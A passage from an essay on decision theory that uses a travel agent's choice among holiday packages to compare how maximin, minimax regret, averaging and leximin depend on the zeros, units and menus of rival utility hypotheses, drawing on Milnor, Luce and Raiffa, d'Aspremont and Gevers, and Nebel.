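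Minimax regret therefore sets a zero point for each hypothesis, although this zero depends on which options are available. It doesn't set a unit, so even after the best options are set to 0, multiplying B by 10 leaves the trek at 0 but moves the city break from −5 to −50.

Puppe and Schlag use the same alignment in a proof that certain axioms single out minimax regret, and credit the step to the statistician Herman Chernoff. They mix every option with the same lottery, which may differ from state to state, and choose the lottery in each state so that every column has the same maximum. The mixing probability is the same in every state, so all the columns shrink by the same factor, and the step changes their zero points but not their relative units. Puppe and Schlag conclude that rules based on differences within a state still require comparability across states, even though they might seem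 not to.

Other benchmarks would cancel the shifts equally well. Anderson and Zachary consider measuring each decision against the mean or the median of what is available in a scenario, and Puppe and Schlag discuss *maximin joy*, which measures each option against the worst. Adding a constant to a hypothesis's utilities adds the same constant to any of these benchmarks, and multiplying the utilities multiplies the benchmark by the same factor. But the choice of benchmark can change the decision. With B multiplied by 10, minimax regret selects the trek, while maximin with any of the other three benchmarks selects the city break. The cancellation of shifts is therefore no reason to prefer the best option as the benchmark, and that choice needs a separate argument.

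Units can also matter where zeros don't within one person's utility function. *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (Braziunas and Boutilier, 2012) describes a common model in which a product's utility is the sum of contributions from its attributes, such as price and size. A user can first rate the levels of each attribute separately, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. Those ratings don't determine how much the step from worst to best on one attribute matters compared with the same step on another. Braziunas and Boutilier determine this by asking the user about a few complete products. This works because one person has preferences over both attributes, but it wouldn't work for A and B because nobody's preferences cover both.

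### A transformation that only maximin survives

When each candidate utility function undergoes an affine rescaling, the scales must be equal to guarantee that the choice under either maximin or minimax regret stays unchanged. For maximin, the shifts must be equal too.

However, some transformations that preserve maximin's ranking can change minimax regret's ranking. If we treat the cells of the table as the utilities of sure outcomes, maximin's ranking stays the same under any increasing transformation of the whole table, such as cubing every number.

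| Option | A cubed | B cubed | Lowest | Regret under A | Regret under B | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x (beach) | 1000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 729 | 729 |
| y (city) | 216 | 64 | 64 | 784 | 665 | 784 |
| z (trek) | 0 | 729 | 0 | 1000 | 0 | 1000 |

After cubing, maximin still chooses the city break, but minimax regret switches to the beach. Cubing widens the gaps between large numbers more than the gaps between small ones. Originally the city break falls 4 short of the best package under A and 5 short under B. After cubing it falls 784 short under A, more than the beach's shortfall of 729 under B.

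So each rule requires some information that the other doesn't. Adding 10 to B alone changes maximin's choice but not minimax regret's, and cubing every cell does the reverse. If the cells are expected utilities, though, only affine rescalings are allowed, and minimax regret requires strictly less information than maximin. Maximin has the advantage when the outcomes are certain and the agent can rank all the cells in a single order but doesn't know the sizes of the gaps between them.

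### Randomizing between the packages

The choices above jump from one package to another as B's unit changes. An agent avoids these jumps if it can book at random with probabilities it chooses.

If the city break has sold out and B is multiplied by b, an agent that books the trek with probability q and the beach otherwise has an expected regret of 10q under A and 9b·(1 − q) under B. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at q = 9b/(10 + 9b). With b = 1, the agent books the trek with probability 9/19, and its largest expected regret is about 4.7, compared with 9 if it booked the beach outright. The 4.7 limit applies to expected regret before the draw, since afterwards the client is on one holiday or the other.

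*Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) gives the general formula for minimax regret with two options. The probability of choosing an option is the largest regret from missing it when it is better, divided by the sum of that regret and the same regret for the other option. If each option is better under some hypothesis, both regrets are positive and minimax regret always randomizes, whereas maximin randomizes only in some cases. In one example from the same work, the first option has utilities 1 and 0 in two states, the second has 0 and 1, and maximin chooses each with probability 1/2. If we add 0.5 to both options' utilities in the first state, maximin chooses the second option with probability 3/4, while minimax regret still chooses each with probability 1/2. Shifts therefore still affect maximin but not minimax regret when the agent randomizes.

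With all three packages on sale, the best mixture depends on b as follows.

| Multiplier on B | Best single package | Best mixture | Largest expected regret of the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | beach | 80% beach, 20% city | 0.82 |
| 0.8 | city | 100% city | 4 |
| 1 | city | 91% city, 9% trek | 4.55 |
| 2 | city or trek | 62.5% city, 37.5% trek | 6.25 |
| 10 | trek | 18% city, 82% trek | 8.93 |

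For b up to 0.8, the agent books the city break with probability 9b/(4 + 4b) and otherwise the beach. For b of at least 0.8, it books the city break with probability 10/(6 + 5b) and otherwise the trek. Both formulas give 1 at b = 0.8, and the probabilities change smoothly on either side, so a small error in b has only a small effect. This would help if the agent knew b roughly, but it doesn't know b at all, and the probability of the city break can be anything between 0 and 1 depending on b.

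*Randomized Minmax Regret for Combinatorial Optimization Under Uncertainty* (2014) treats randomized choice as a game against an adversary who randomizes over the scenarios. In the travel agent's game, when b is at least 0.8, the adversary picks A with probability 5b/(6 + 5b). The city break and the trek then have the same expected regret, and the beach has more. The probability of A is 5/11 when b = 1 and about 0.89 when b = 10. The adversary's probabilities depend on the unit of B, just as the agent's do, so they aren't evidence about which hypothesis is right.

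Randomizing also changes which packages minimax regret can choose. Suppose again that the city break is worth 3 under B instead of 4. Its regrets are then 4 under A and 6 under B, and if the agent has to book a single package, minimax regret still chooses it. But a lottery with a 60 per cent chance of the beach and a 40 per cent chance of the trek is worth 6 under A and 3.6 under B. The lottery equals the city break under A and beats it under B, so the city break is no longer Pareto-optimal. No multiplier makes it part of the best mixture. Qiu and colleagues describe a similar difference for weighted sums. Maximizing them can yield every Pareto-optimal policy when agents may randomize, but can miss some when they may not.

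The beach stays Pareto-optimal, but no positive multiplier makes the agent book it for certain. The argument for free weights relied on a smallest positive regret, which doesn't exist once the menu includes every mixture. However small b is, moving a little probability from the beach to the city break lowers expected regret under B and adds only a little under A.

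## What does minimax regret give up in order to ignore shifts?

Minimax regret ignores shifts because it compares each package with the best one on the menu. An extra package can therefore change the agent's choice even if the agent doesn't book it. Suppose the agency starts selling a polar expedition (d). It is worth −5 under A, where the client wants a rest, and 20 under B, where the client wants an adventure.

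| Option | A | B | Largest regret without d | Regret under A with d | Regret under B with d | Largest regret with d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x (beach) | 10 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| y (city) | 6 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| z (trek) | 0 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 11 | 11 |
| d (expedition) | −5 | 20 | – | 15 | 0 | 15 |

Adding the expedition to the menu switches the agent's choice from the city break to the trek, which previously ranked last. The expedition raises the best utility under B from 9 to 20, so every other package's regret under B rises by 11, while regrets under A stay the same. Minimax regret ignores shifts that come from the choice of zero, but a change in the menu can still shift the regrets under one utility function relative to those under the other.

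This doesn't depend on the exact numbers, because the agent books the trek whenever the expedition's utility under B is between 14 and 24. Below 14 it still books the city break, and above 24 it books the expedition. Randomizing doesn't remove the effect. Adding an expedition worth −10 under A and 14 under B would lower the probability of the city break in the best mixture from 10/11 to 5/11, even though the agent would never book that expedition.

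Minimax regret thus violates *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, the principle that the ranking of two options depends only on those two options. Maximin satisfies it, because an option's lowest utility doesn't depend on which other options are available. The expedition's lowest utility is −5, so maximin ranks it last and keeps the other three packages in the same order as before.

### Milnor's ten axioms

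*Games Against Nature* (Milnor 1951), a RAND Corporation memorandum published in 1954, uses axioms to compare rules for ranking the rows of a table whose columns are states of the world. *Individual Decision Making under Uncertainty*, a chapter of the textbook *Games and Decisions* (Luce and Raiffa 1957), summarizes the results for four rules: maximin, minimax regret, a rule that averages each row with equal weights, and Leonid Hurwicz's optimism-pessimism rule, which takes a weighted average of each row's best and worst entries.

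All four rules satisfy six of the ten axioms. They rank all the rows without cycles (ordering), and the names of the rows and columns don't affect the ranking (symmetry). A row with a higher number in every column ranks higher (strong domination), and a preference that holds all along a converging sequence of tables can't reverse in the limit (continuity). A common rescaling doesn't change the ranking (linearity), and adding a row that is nowhere better than some existing row doesn't change how the existing rows are ranked (special row adjunction). The rules differ on the other four axioms.

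| Axiom | Equal-weight average | Maximin | Hurwicz | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row adjunction: adding a row never changes the order of the old rows | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Column linearity: adding a constant to one column never changes the order | yes | no | no | yes |
| Column duplication: listing a column twice never changes the order | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Convexity: a coin toss between two tied rows is at least as good as either | yes | yes | no | yes |

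Row adjunction is Milnor's version of independence of irrelevant alternatives. Milnor proved that the average is the only rule that satisfies both row adjunction and column linearity while also satisfying ordering, symmetry and strong domination.

The proof is short with two columns, and the beach and the city break illustrate it. If we add 6 to B, the beach is worth 10 and 6, and the city break is worth 6 and 10. Swapping the columns turns each package into the other, so a symmetric rule must tie them when they are the only options. By column linearity they also tie before we add the 6, and by row adjunction they tie on every larger menu. The same steps work for any two options with equal totals, because some shift makes them mirror images. Strong domination then puts the option with the higher total first, so the rule ranks by totals, or equivalently by averages.

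Maximin and minimax regret avoid this conclusion in different ways. Maximin prefers the city break to the beach on the original numbers but ties them after we add 6 to B. If only these two packages are on sale, minimax regret ties them before and after the shift, since each has a largest regret of 4. In the original table, the trek raises the best utility under B from 4 to 9, so the city break wins with a largest regret of 5, compared with 9 for the beach. Minimax regret therefore prefers the city break to the beach only because the trek is available.

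Averaging has a drawback too, because it violates column duplication. Suppose the agent splits B into two hypotheses, an adventurous client who drinks tea and an adventurous client who drinks coffee, both with B's utilities for every package. The totals change from 10, 10 and 9 to 10, 14 and 18, which moves the trek from last to first. The split doesn't affect the worst-case rules. They keep this advantage in full when applied to utility hypotheses instead of states, since there is rarely a natural way to decide how finely to divide the hypotheses.

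### A bonus that the choice can't affect

Luce and Raiffa defend column linearity with an example. Suppose the decision-maker will receive an extra $10 if a certain state is actual, whatever they choose. The bonus seems irrelevant to what they should choose, so adding its value to that state's column shouldn't change the ranking of the options.

Someone cautious might disagree. If being cautious means focusing most on the state in which things look worst, a bonus can matter because it can change which state is worst. This is why adding 10 to B makes maximin switch to the beach.

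Chernoff (1954) replaced column linearity with an axiom that Luce and Raiffa credit to Rubin and find more compelling. It applies when an agent faces the real decision with probability p and otherwise gets a result that depends on the state but not on the choice. The agent should then choose as if the real decision were certain, because the choice matters only if that decision arises.

Suppose that after the agent books, the airline tosses a coin, and on tails it cancels every holiday and sends the client a voucher for climbing equipment, worth 0 under A and 10 under B. The expected utilities under A and B are then 5 and 5 for the beach, 3 and 7 for the city break, and 0 and 9.5 for the trek. Maximin now picks the beach, although the booking matters only if the coin lands heads, and in that case maximin picks the city break. An agent using maximin would therefore want to change the booking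 as soon as the coin landed heads. Minimax regret still picks the city break, because the chance of a voucher halves every regret.

Column linearity follows from this axiom. Take any table T, and let T′ be the same table with c added to every entry in column B. Mixing T half and half with a voucher worth 0 under A and c under B gives the same numbers as mixing T′ half and half with a voucher worth 0 under both. By the axiom, neither mixture changes the ranking, so T and T′ have the same ranking.

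The case for ignoring shifts is stronger for utility hypotheses than Luce and Raiffa's story suggests. In their story, a $10 bonus makes the decision-maker richer in one state, and a cautious person can at least argue that this matters. But if A and B have no common zero, adding 10 to B gives the client nothing, and a rule whose choice changes as a result depends on an arbitrary choice of zero for B.

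### The case against letting unchosen options matter

Luce and Raiffa quote three objections to minimax regret from Chernoff. One is that nobody has shown that differences in utility measure regret, which would make a fall from 5 to 3 as regrettable as a fall from 11 to 9. Another is that a tiny advantage in one state can outweigh a considerable advantage in another. The third, which Chernoff considered very serious, is that removing an undesirable option can change the choice among the others. Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, makes the same point with a customer who hears that the butcher has geese and therefore buys a duck instead of a chicken.

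Sometimes a new option should change the choice. In one of Luce and Raiffa's examples, a diner in an unfamiliar restaurant orders salmon, hears that snails and frogs' legs are also available, and switches to steak. The diner detests snails and frogs' legs but has learned from the menu that this is probably a good restaurant. If the agency offered the expedition only because the client had asked about polar travel, the offer would likewise be evidence for B. But under minimax regret, the choice switches to the trek even when the offer provides no evidence.

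The switch also lets outsiders influence the decision. Anderson and Zachary warn that firms can game a planner who uses minimax regret to choose between their projects. A tour operator that sells treks could do the same to the travel agent by listing an expedition it never expects to sell.

One response is to compare options only in pairs, so that no third option can interfere. This works with two hypotheses, but it gives the same ranking as the totals. If one option is better under A and the other under B, the one with the bigger advantage has both the smaller regret and the higher total. With three or more hypotheses, the pairwise comparisons can form a cycle. Luce and Raiffa describe one, and the following utilities produce the regrets in their example.

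| Act | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| Second | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Third | 5 | 2 | 10 |

The first act beats the second, with a largest regret of 5 against 10. The second beats the third, with 6 against 8, and the third beats the first, with 5 against 9. An agent who held the first act and received one offer at a time would swap it for the third, then the second, then the first again. Minimax regret picks the third act from the full menu, so the agent can avoid cycles by considering the whole menu at once, but only if it accepts that the menu affects the ranking.

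### Defences of menu dependence

Savage grants that it would be absurd to call the duck the best purchase only when there are geese. But he never claimed that minimax regret finds the best act. He presents it as a rule of thumb for cases with no workable notion of "best". He also describes a case in which the switch looks sensible. A banquet committee is about to agree on chicken, hears that goose is available too, and compromises on duck.

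The travel agent's hypotheses are a little like members of that committee. When the trek is the best available option under B, the city break has a regret of only 5 under B. Adding the expedition raises that regret to 16, and a compromise that takes this into account moves towards B. Nehring (2000), in *A Theory of Rational Choice under Ignorance*, defends a different menu-dependent rule on similar grounds, treating the best choice as a compromise rather than the winner of a series of pairwise contests. In a later paper, Nehring argues that choices meant to be robust are inherently context-dependent and can legitimately violate the usual consistency conditions. I think this is the most promising defence for utility hypotheses, but it doesn't explain why the choice should move towards B because of an option that would be a disaster under A and that no compromise would select.

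Another defence is based on feelings. *Regret aversion and opportunity dependence* (Hayashi 2008) gives axioms for a decision-maker who anticipates regretting missed opportunities, with a version of minimax regret as a special case. For such a person, missing the expedition is part of the outcome of booking the trek, so the expedition isn't irrelevant. Dependence on the available options still makes it hard to stick to plans. If the expedition sells out after the agent has settled on the trek but before it has paid, recalculating leads it back to the city break. *Context dependence and consistency in dynamic choice under uncertainty* (Hayashi 2008) examines how far choices can depend on context and remain consistent over time.

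This defence assumes that the decision-maker eventually finds out what it missed. *Minimax regret with imperfect ex-post knowledge of the state* (Bonanno 2021) drops that assumption. In one example with three states, the first act pays $10, $10 and $2, the second pays $1, $30 and $1, and the third pays $4, $18 and $7. Ordinary minimax regret picks the second act, whose largest regret is 9. But if the decision-maker learns only the payment, someone who chose the first act and received $10 can't tell whether the state was the first, in which that act was best, or the second, in which another act would have paid $30. Bonanno counts no regret in that case, so the first act's largest regret falls from 20 to 5 and it becomes the choice. A travel agent might learn a client's tastes from a complaint, but a person torn between two moral theories may never learn which one is right, and so would have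 little regret to anticipate.

*Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences* (Stoye, 2011) treats violations of independence as a sign of the decision-maker's uncertainty. An agent sure of hypothesis A would have regrets only under A, so its ranking would be the same on every menu. The ranking can depend on the menu only when the agent takes more than one hypothesis seriously.

As Anderson and Zachary explain, Stoye's axioms for minimax regret keep two limited forms of independence. The first covers menus where each option's outcome is the same in every scenario, and the second covers adding options that are no better than the best existing option in any scenario. Only the second applies directly to utility hypotheses, since it compares options within a single hypothesis. The first would require each option to have the same utility under A and B, which depends on the zeros and units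 chosen for them.

### Measuring from the worst option instead

Minimax regret keeps the second form, so an inferior product can't change how the rule ranks the others. It can under maximin joy, which uses the worst option on the menu as its benchmark. Gulko and Leung (2015) study maximin joy under another name in *Maximin Safety* and credit Hayashi with mentioning it first, in a proof.

Suppose the agency adds a second beach holiday, next to a building site, worth 5 under A and −8 under B. It is worse than the original beach holiday under both hypotheses. Before the addition, maximin joy picks the city break, whose smallest advantage over the worst package is 4. Afterwards, the worst utility under B is −8, so the original beach holiday is at least 8 above the worst package under each hypothesis, while the city break is only 6 above it under A. Maximin joy therefore switches to the original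 beach holiday. Minimax regret stays with the city break, because the new holiday isn't the best package under either hypothesis.

People sometimes choose this way. In an experiment cited by Gulko and Leung, 36 per cent of participants took a good pen instead of $6. When a second group could also choose a worse pen, 46 per cent took the good one. Gulko and Leung count this *decoy effect* in favour of maximin joy as a description of behaviour. They think it depends on the individual and the decision whether it is better to be insensitive to new worst options or to new best ones.

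### What the axioms assume about the columns

Puppe and Schlag ask whether axioms like Milnor's still single out each rule when different outcomes are possible in different states. Suppose the only possible payoffs are 0 and 1 in the first state, and 10, 20 and 25 in the second. One act yields 0 in the first state and 20 in the second, and another yields 1 and 10. Maximin picks the second act, because its worst payoff is 1 and the first act's is 0. A rule that ignores the first state and applies maximin to the second picks the first act, yet it satisfies every axiom that Milnor used to characterize maximin. So the axioms don't explain why a cautious agent should concentrate on the first state, where every possible payoff is lower.

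To restore the result, Puppe and Schlag require the payoff ranges of any two states to overlap, so that the best possible outcome in each is strictly better than the worst possible outcome in the other. Sharing only an endpoint is not enough. If one act yields 0 in the first state and 20 in the second, another yields 1 in both, and no other payoffs are possible, then the two ranges share only the value 1, and the axioms allow either ranking of the acts.

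Given overlap, two further axioms single out each rule when added to ordering, symmetry, domination, continuity, convexity and column duplication. One concerns new options, and the other is a version of Chernoff's axiom in which mixing the decision with an unavoidable result leaves the ranking unchanged.

| Rule | New options that leave the old ranking unchanged | Unavoidable results that leave the ranking unchanged |
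|---|---|---|
| Maximin | all | those worth the same in every state |
| Minimax regret | those never uniquely best in any state | all, even if their worth differs between states |
| Maximin joy | those never uniquely worst in any state | all, even if their worth differs between states |

Minimax regret also needs the utility ranges of the states to overlap, although both states affect its choice in the example. It picks the first act, whose largest regret is 1, over the second, whose largest regret is 10. It would pick the second if that act's utility of 10 were raised to 19.5. But when the ranges don't overlap, the axioms for minimax regret also permit rules that ignore one of the states. This is why Puppe and Schlag hold that minimax regret needs comparability across states.

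The symmetry axiom compares utilities across columns, although it looks like a statement of ignorance, on which no column counts for more because of its name. In the proof for the beach and the city break, it implied that 10 under A and 6 under B are exactly as good as 6 under A and 10 under B, which follows only if a number means the same thing in either column. Puppe and Schlag therefore allow two columns to be swapped only when each one's outcomes have equally good counterparts in the other. This is never possible if the columns' ranges don't overlap, so symmetry then doesn't determine how the columns compare. When the ranges do overlap, Puppe and Schlag can mix every entry with the same middling outcome until all the entries lie in the shared range, where symmetry applies.

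Puppe and Schlag can call outcomes in different states equally good because they assume a single preference that covers all of them. The travel agent has no such preference. The ranges of A and B overlap on the original numbers, but adding 100 to B separates them without changing anything about the client. There is also no fact about which unavoidable results are worth the same under both hypotheses, so the axiom for maximin in the last column of the table has no definite meaning here.

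The axiom for minimax regret in that column does carry over, because it applies to every unavoidable result. It removes the need for a shared zero, but symmetry still requires a shared unit. If only the beach and the city break are on sale, symmetry makes them tie, so losing 4 under A counts as being as bad as losing 4 under B. If we double B first, the city break wins, because its largest regret is 4 and the beach's is 8. An agent who is completely ignorant about which hypothesis is right has no more reason to apply symmetry to the first table than to the second.

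Giving up symmetry would leave the relative importance of the columns undetermined. Luce and Raiffa report a theorem of this kind for axioms close to Milnor's, including Chernoff's axiom and a form of independence of irrelevant alternatives. Any rule that satisfies them chooses only options with the highest weighted average, for some fixed set of weights on the columns, and adding symmetry makes the weights equal. The weights can serve as probabilities when the columns are states, but when the columns are utility hypotheses, the weights must also convert units of A into units of B, and these axioms don't determine the conversion rate.

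## Which comparisons between hypotheses does each rule assume?

Welfare economists face the same conversion problem with people in place of hypotheses, and in the 1970s they worked out which rules each kind of comparison can support. In their framework, which comes from Amartya Sen, a rule must rank the options for any possible table of utilities, with a row for each option and a column for each person.

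The columns can stand for hypotheses instead of people. *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability* (d'Aspremont and Gevers, 2002) describes the framework as an application of multi-objective decision theory, in which each column records how the options look from one viewpoint. A utility hypothesis is a viewpoint in this sense, so the theorems apply without any change to the mathematics. The axioms may still be less attractive for hypotheses than for people.

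### Five classes of information

D'Aspremont and Gevers (1977) specify what information a rule may use by listing the changes to the table that must not change the ranking. The more changes they list, the less information the rule can use. *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, 1999) identifies the usable information by the same test that List uses for comparisons between people.

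Five classes matter here. All of them preserve each hypothesis's own ranking of the options, but they differ in what else they preserve.

| Class | Permitted changes | Sizes of gains within one hypothesis | Levels across hypotheses | Sizes of gains across hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal, no comparison | a different increasing function for each hypothesis | no | no | no |
| Cardinal, no comparison | a different scale and shift for each hypothesis | yes | no | no |
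| Ordinal, common levels | one increasing function for the whole table | no | yes | no |
| Cardinal, common units | one scale for the whole table, a different shift for each hypothesis | yes | no | yes |
| Full cardinal comparison | one scale and one shift for the whole table | yes | yes | yes |

The earlier examples showed that shifting one hypothesis's utilities can reverse a level comparison, and doubling them can reverse a unit comparison. The ordinal classes also don't preserve the relative sizes of gains within a single hypothesis. Under A, the city break beats the trek by 6 and the beach beats the city break by 4, but squaring every number changes these gaps to 36 and 64.

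The next table shows which rules each class supports. *Unanimity* ranks one option above another only if the first is at least as good under every hypothesis and better under at least one. The *sum* ranks options by their total utility across the hypotheses.

| Class | Unanimity | Maximin | Minimax regret | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal, no comparison | yes | no | no | no |
| Cardinal, no comparison | yes | no | no | no |
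| Ordinal, common levels | yes | yes, for sure outcomes | no | no |
| Cardinal, common units | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Full cardinal comparison | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The travel agent has no comparison between its two columns, so unanimity is the only one of these rules it can use. Unanimity doesn't rank the beach, the city break and the trek, because all three are Pareto-optimal. Under the usual axioms, a complete ranking in either of the first two classes has to follow a single hypothesis, as the next section explains.

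Because the agent's cells are expected utilities, maximin needs full cardinal comparison here, while minimax regret and the sum need only common units.

Shilov, Elokda and colleagues (2025), in *Welfare and Cost Aggregation for Multi-Agent Control*, present these classes to engineers who design systems for sharing water or road space. They suggest that a designer can either start with the comparisons that seem justified and see which rules remain, or start with a rule and see what further information it requires. They also warn that designers often assume full comparison without noticing.

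### Common levels lead to leximin

The table doesn't exclude other rules in each class. D'Aspremont and Gevers prove two theorems that do, given further axioms. Both theorems assume independence of irrelevant alternatives, strong Pareto (an option ranks higher if it is at least as good under every hypothesis and better under at least one), and anonymity (swapping whole columns makes no difference).

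For the class with common levels, d'Aspremont and Gevers add *separability*, which requires the rule to ignore any hypothesis under which all the options are equally good. This leaves only leximin, the version of maximin that breaks ties, and *leximax*, which starts from the highest utility rather than the lowest. A last axiom excludes leximax.

Common levels push a rule to one extreme or the other. Suppose option p is worth 2 under A and 8 under B, and option q is worth 1 under A and 9 under B. An increasing function can turn 1, 2, 8 and 9 into any other four numbers in the same order. It can turn 9 into 1,000 and leave the rest alone, so a rule that ranks p above q must still do so when p is worth 992 less under B and only 1 more under A. It can also turn 1 into −1,000, so a rule that ranks q above p must still do so when q is worth 1,002 less under A and only 1 more under B.

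The rule can't tie p and q either. If it did, it would also have to tie p with the version of q that is worth 1,000 under B, but by strong Pareto that version is better than the original q. So in a conflict like this, the rule must always favour the hypothesis with the lower numbers or always favour the one with the higher numbers.

With more than two hypotheses, a rule could instead rank options by their median utility, but separability excludes this. In *Measurement Scales and Welfarist Social Choice*, Morreau and Weymark (2016) discuss majority judgment, a voting method that compares options by their median grade and requires only common levels. Suppose a third hypothesis, C, gives p and q the same utility. If that utility is 0, the medians are 2 for p and 1 for q, so p wins. If it is 10, the medians are 8 and 9, so q wins. The ranking depends on the utility C assigns, even though C assigns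 the same utility to both options.

Plain maximin violates separability too. Suppose the travel agent adds the hypothesis that the client hates travelling, under which all three packages are worth −5. Every package then has a minimum of −5, so maximin ties them. Leximin then compares the second-lowest utilities, which are 0, 4 and 0, and still selects the city break. The new column doesn't change the rankings by minimax regret or by the sum, because no package has any regret under it and it adds the same amount to every total. Any rule whose ranking is unaffected by separate shifts is separable in this sense, since a shift can turn a column of −5s into a column of any other constant.

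The theorem therefore supports leximin, and it supports maximin only as an approximation to leximin. The approximation is poor when some hypothesis gives every option the same very low utility.

### Common units lead to the sum

For the class with common units, independence, strong Pareto and anonymity are enough to single out the sum. D'Aspremont and Gevers adapted this result from Milnor. The proof with the beach and the city break in the previous section covers the case of two hypotheses.

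With more hypotheses, the proof alternates between two moves. The first sorts each option's utilities from lowest to highest. D'Aspremont and Gevers show that the three axioms make an option exactly as good as any rearrangement of its utilities, so sorting doesn't affect the ranking. The second subtracts the smaller of the two entries in each column from both options, which is a shift. Here are the moves for two options whose utilities each total 12.

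| Move | p | q |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 7, 3, 2 | 1, 5, 6 |
| Sort | 2, 3, 7 | 1, 5, 6 |
| Subtract 1, 3, 6 | 1, 0, 1 | 0, 2, 0 |
| Sort | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 2 |
| Subtract 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Sort | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |

The options are now identical, so they must have tied at the start. Each subtraction after the first produces at least one new zero, so the process always ends. Any two options with equal totals must therefore tie, and by strong Pareto, an option with a higher total ranks above one with a lower total.

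The proof never uses a change of scale. Anonymity introduces the common unit, as Milnor's symmetry axiom did. Shilov and colleagues note that without anonymity, the rule is a weighted sum.

Nebel (2023), in *Ethics without numbers*, argues that the theorem is much less persuasive than it looks. If levels can't be compared, there is no fact about whether 7 under A is the same level as 7 under B, so sorting makes no sense. We can rearrange only gains and losses. Nebel therefore replaces anonymity with an axiom that makes the ranking of two options depend only on the list of gains and losses between them, whichever hypotheses they fall under.

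This axiom is very close to the conclusion. Switching from the beach to the city break loses 4 under A and gains 4 under B. Switching back gains 4 under A and loses 4 under B, which is the same list in a different order. The rule must judge both switches alike, so it must rank the two packages equally. Nebel proves that the new axiom and strong Pareto imply the sum without any invariance condition. But a cautious agent could reject the axiom, because it rules out giving extra weight to large losses.

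The theorems for leximin and the sum differ mainly in the comparisons they allow. D'Aspremont and Gevers thought it more natural to allow both kinds of comparison, and asked which other rules would then satisfy the remaining axioms. Eric Maskin partly answered this question in 1978, and Nebel restates his result. With full cardinal comparison, the sum is the only rule that satisfies the three shared axioms together with separability and continuity. Leximin violates continuity because it prefers utilities of 1 and 3 to utilities of 1 and 2, but reverses its preference if the 1 in the first pair falls by any amount.

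An agent who gives up separability can mix caution with averaging, for example by scoring each package at the midpoint between its average and lowest utility. The city break then scores 4.5, the beach 2.5 and the trek 2.25. This rule fits the general form that Shilov and colleagues give for full comparison, which is the average plus a term that grows in proportion to the deviations from it.

### Why minimax regret escapes the theorem for the sum

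Minimax regret is unaffected by the same shifts as the sum, and it treats the columns alike. The theorem does not rule it out, because it violates two of the theorem's axioms, strong Pareto and independence of irrelevant alternatives.

Minimax regret violates strong Pareto because it can tie an option with a better one, but this is easy to repair by breaking ties on the second-largest regret, then the third-largest, and so on. This version ranks the original city break, with regrets of 4 and 5, above the one with the worse hotel, with regrets of 5 and 5. It satisfies strong Pareto and anonymity, and separate shifts don't affect its ranking, but it isn't the sum rule. The theorem doesn't rule it out because its ranking of two packages can depend on a third.

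Without common levels, a rule can use only differences within each hypothesis. If it is limited to the beach and the city break, it has one difference for each hypothesis, a loss of 4 under A and a gain of 4 under B. Adding these differences is equivalent to comparing the packages' total utilities. Choosing by the largest difference produces the cycles described in the previous section. Minimax regret avoids the cycles by using the difference between each package and the best one on the menu under each hypothesis. It can then focus on the worst case without comparing levels across hypotheses.

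In their 2002 survey, d'Aspremont and Gevers note that if we weaken independence, comparisons between people can emerge as a by-product of the voting procedure, but they doubt that the resulting rankings are suitable for evaluating outcomes.

### Is a change in the numbers a change of unit?

All these theorems use invariance conditions to limit what a rule can meaningfully depend on. Roberts (2006) points out in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach* that under these limits, even if we can compare both levels and gains, the available rules must ignore a range of distributional issues.

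Morreau and Weymark trace the problem to an ambiguity that Sen noticed in 1977. If every number in a table doubles, everyone may be twice as well off, or we may have halved the unit of measurement. A change of unit shouldn't affect the ranking, but a real change in how well off people are might reasonably affect it, and an invariance condition rules out both effects.

Their example has two people and a rule with a safety net. If both people reach an acceptable minimum under both options, the rule compares total utilities. Otherwise, it compares the lowest utilities.

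| Case | Utilities in x | Utilities in y | Acceptable minimum | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40, 70 | 50, 50 | 25 | x |
| Both people half as well off | 20, 35 | 25, 25 | 25 | y |
| Both people half as well off, unit also halved | 40, 70 | 50, 50 | 50 | y |

The first and last cases have identical utilities, but the right choice differs because the numbers mean different things. Morreau and Weymark therefore make the measuring scale part of the rule's input, along with a procedure that fixes what each number means. For example, the numbers might be life expectancies in years or in half-years. Invariance then requires only that the rule give the same ranking after we translate everything from one scale to the other. On any single scale, the rule can be any ranking that satisfies the other axioms, so with common units the sum is no longer the only possible rule.

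Nebel (2021), in *Utils and Shmutils*, allows the same freedom by treating utilities as quantities with units, like a mass of 5 kilograms, instead of as bare numbers. The acceptable minimum is then a quantity too, so we convert it along with the utilities when we change units. Similarly, someone who needs water at 100°C could state the same requirement as 212°F, so the requirement doesn't treat Celsius as the one correct scale. Nebel objects that Morreau and Weymark need a different rule for each scale, whereas a rule stated in quantities stays the same whatever the unit.

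In the later paper, Nebel extends the idea to cases with no comparisons between people at all. We choose a fixed gain for each person as a yardstick, divide each person's gains by their yardstick, and add up the results. Changing a person's unit multiplies their gains and their yardstick by the same factor, so it doesn't affect the ranking.

The same method works for minimax regret. Suppose the travel agent divides regret under A by the beach's advantage over the city break, and regret under B by the city break's advantage over the beach. Both advantages are 4 in the original table. The largest regrets are then 2.25 for the beach, 1.25 for the city break and 2.5 for the trek, so the agent books the city break. If it instead divides regret under A by the beach's advantage over the trek, the largest regrets are 2.25, 1.25 and 1, so it books the trek. Neither result changes if we rescale A and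 B separately.

The agent can use these yardsticks without having to claim that they are worth the same to the client. Nebel compares choosing them to singling out one temperature and one mass. If one object is below the chosen temperature and another is above the chosen mass, it doesn't follow that the first is cooler than the second is heavy.

I think Nebel is right that a rule of this kind is meaningful. But the agent's booking now depends on which pair of yardsticks it uses, and it has no more reason to pick one pair over another than it had with pairs of units.

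### When a hypothesis is only a ranking of lotteries

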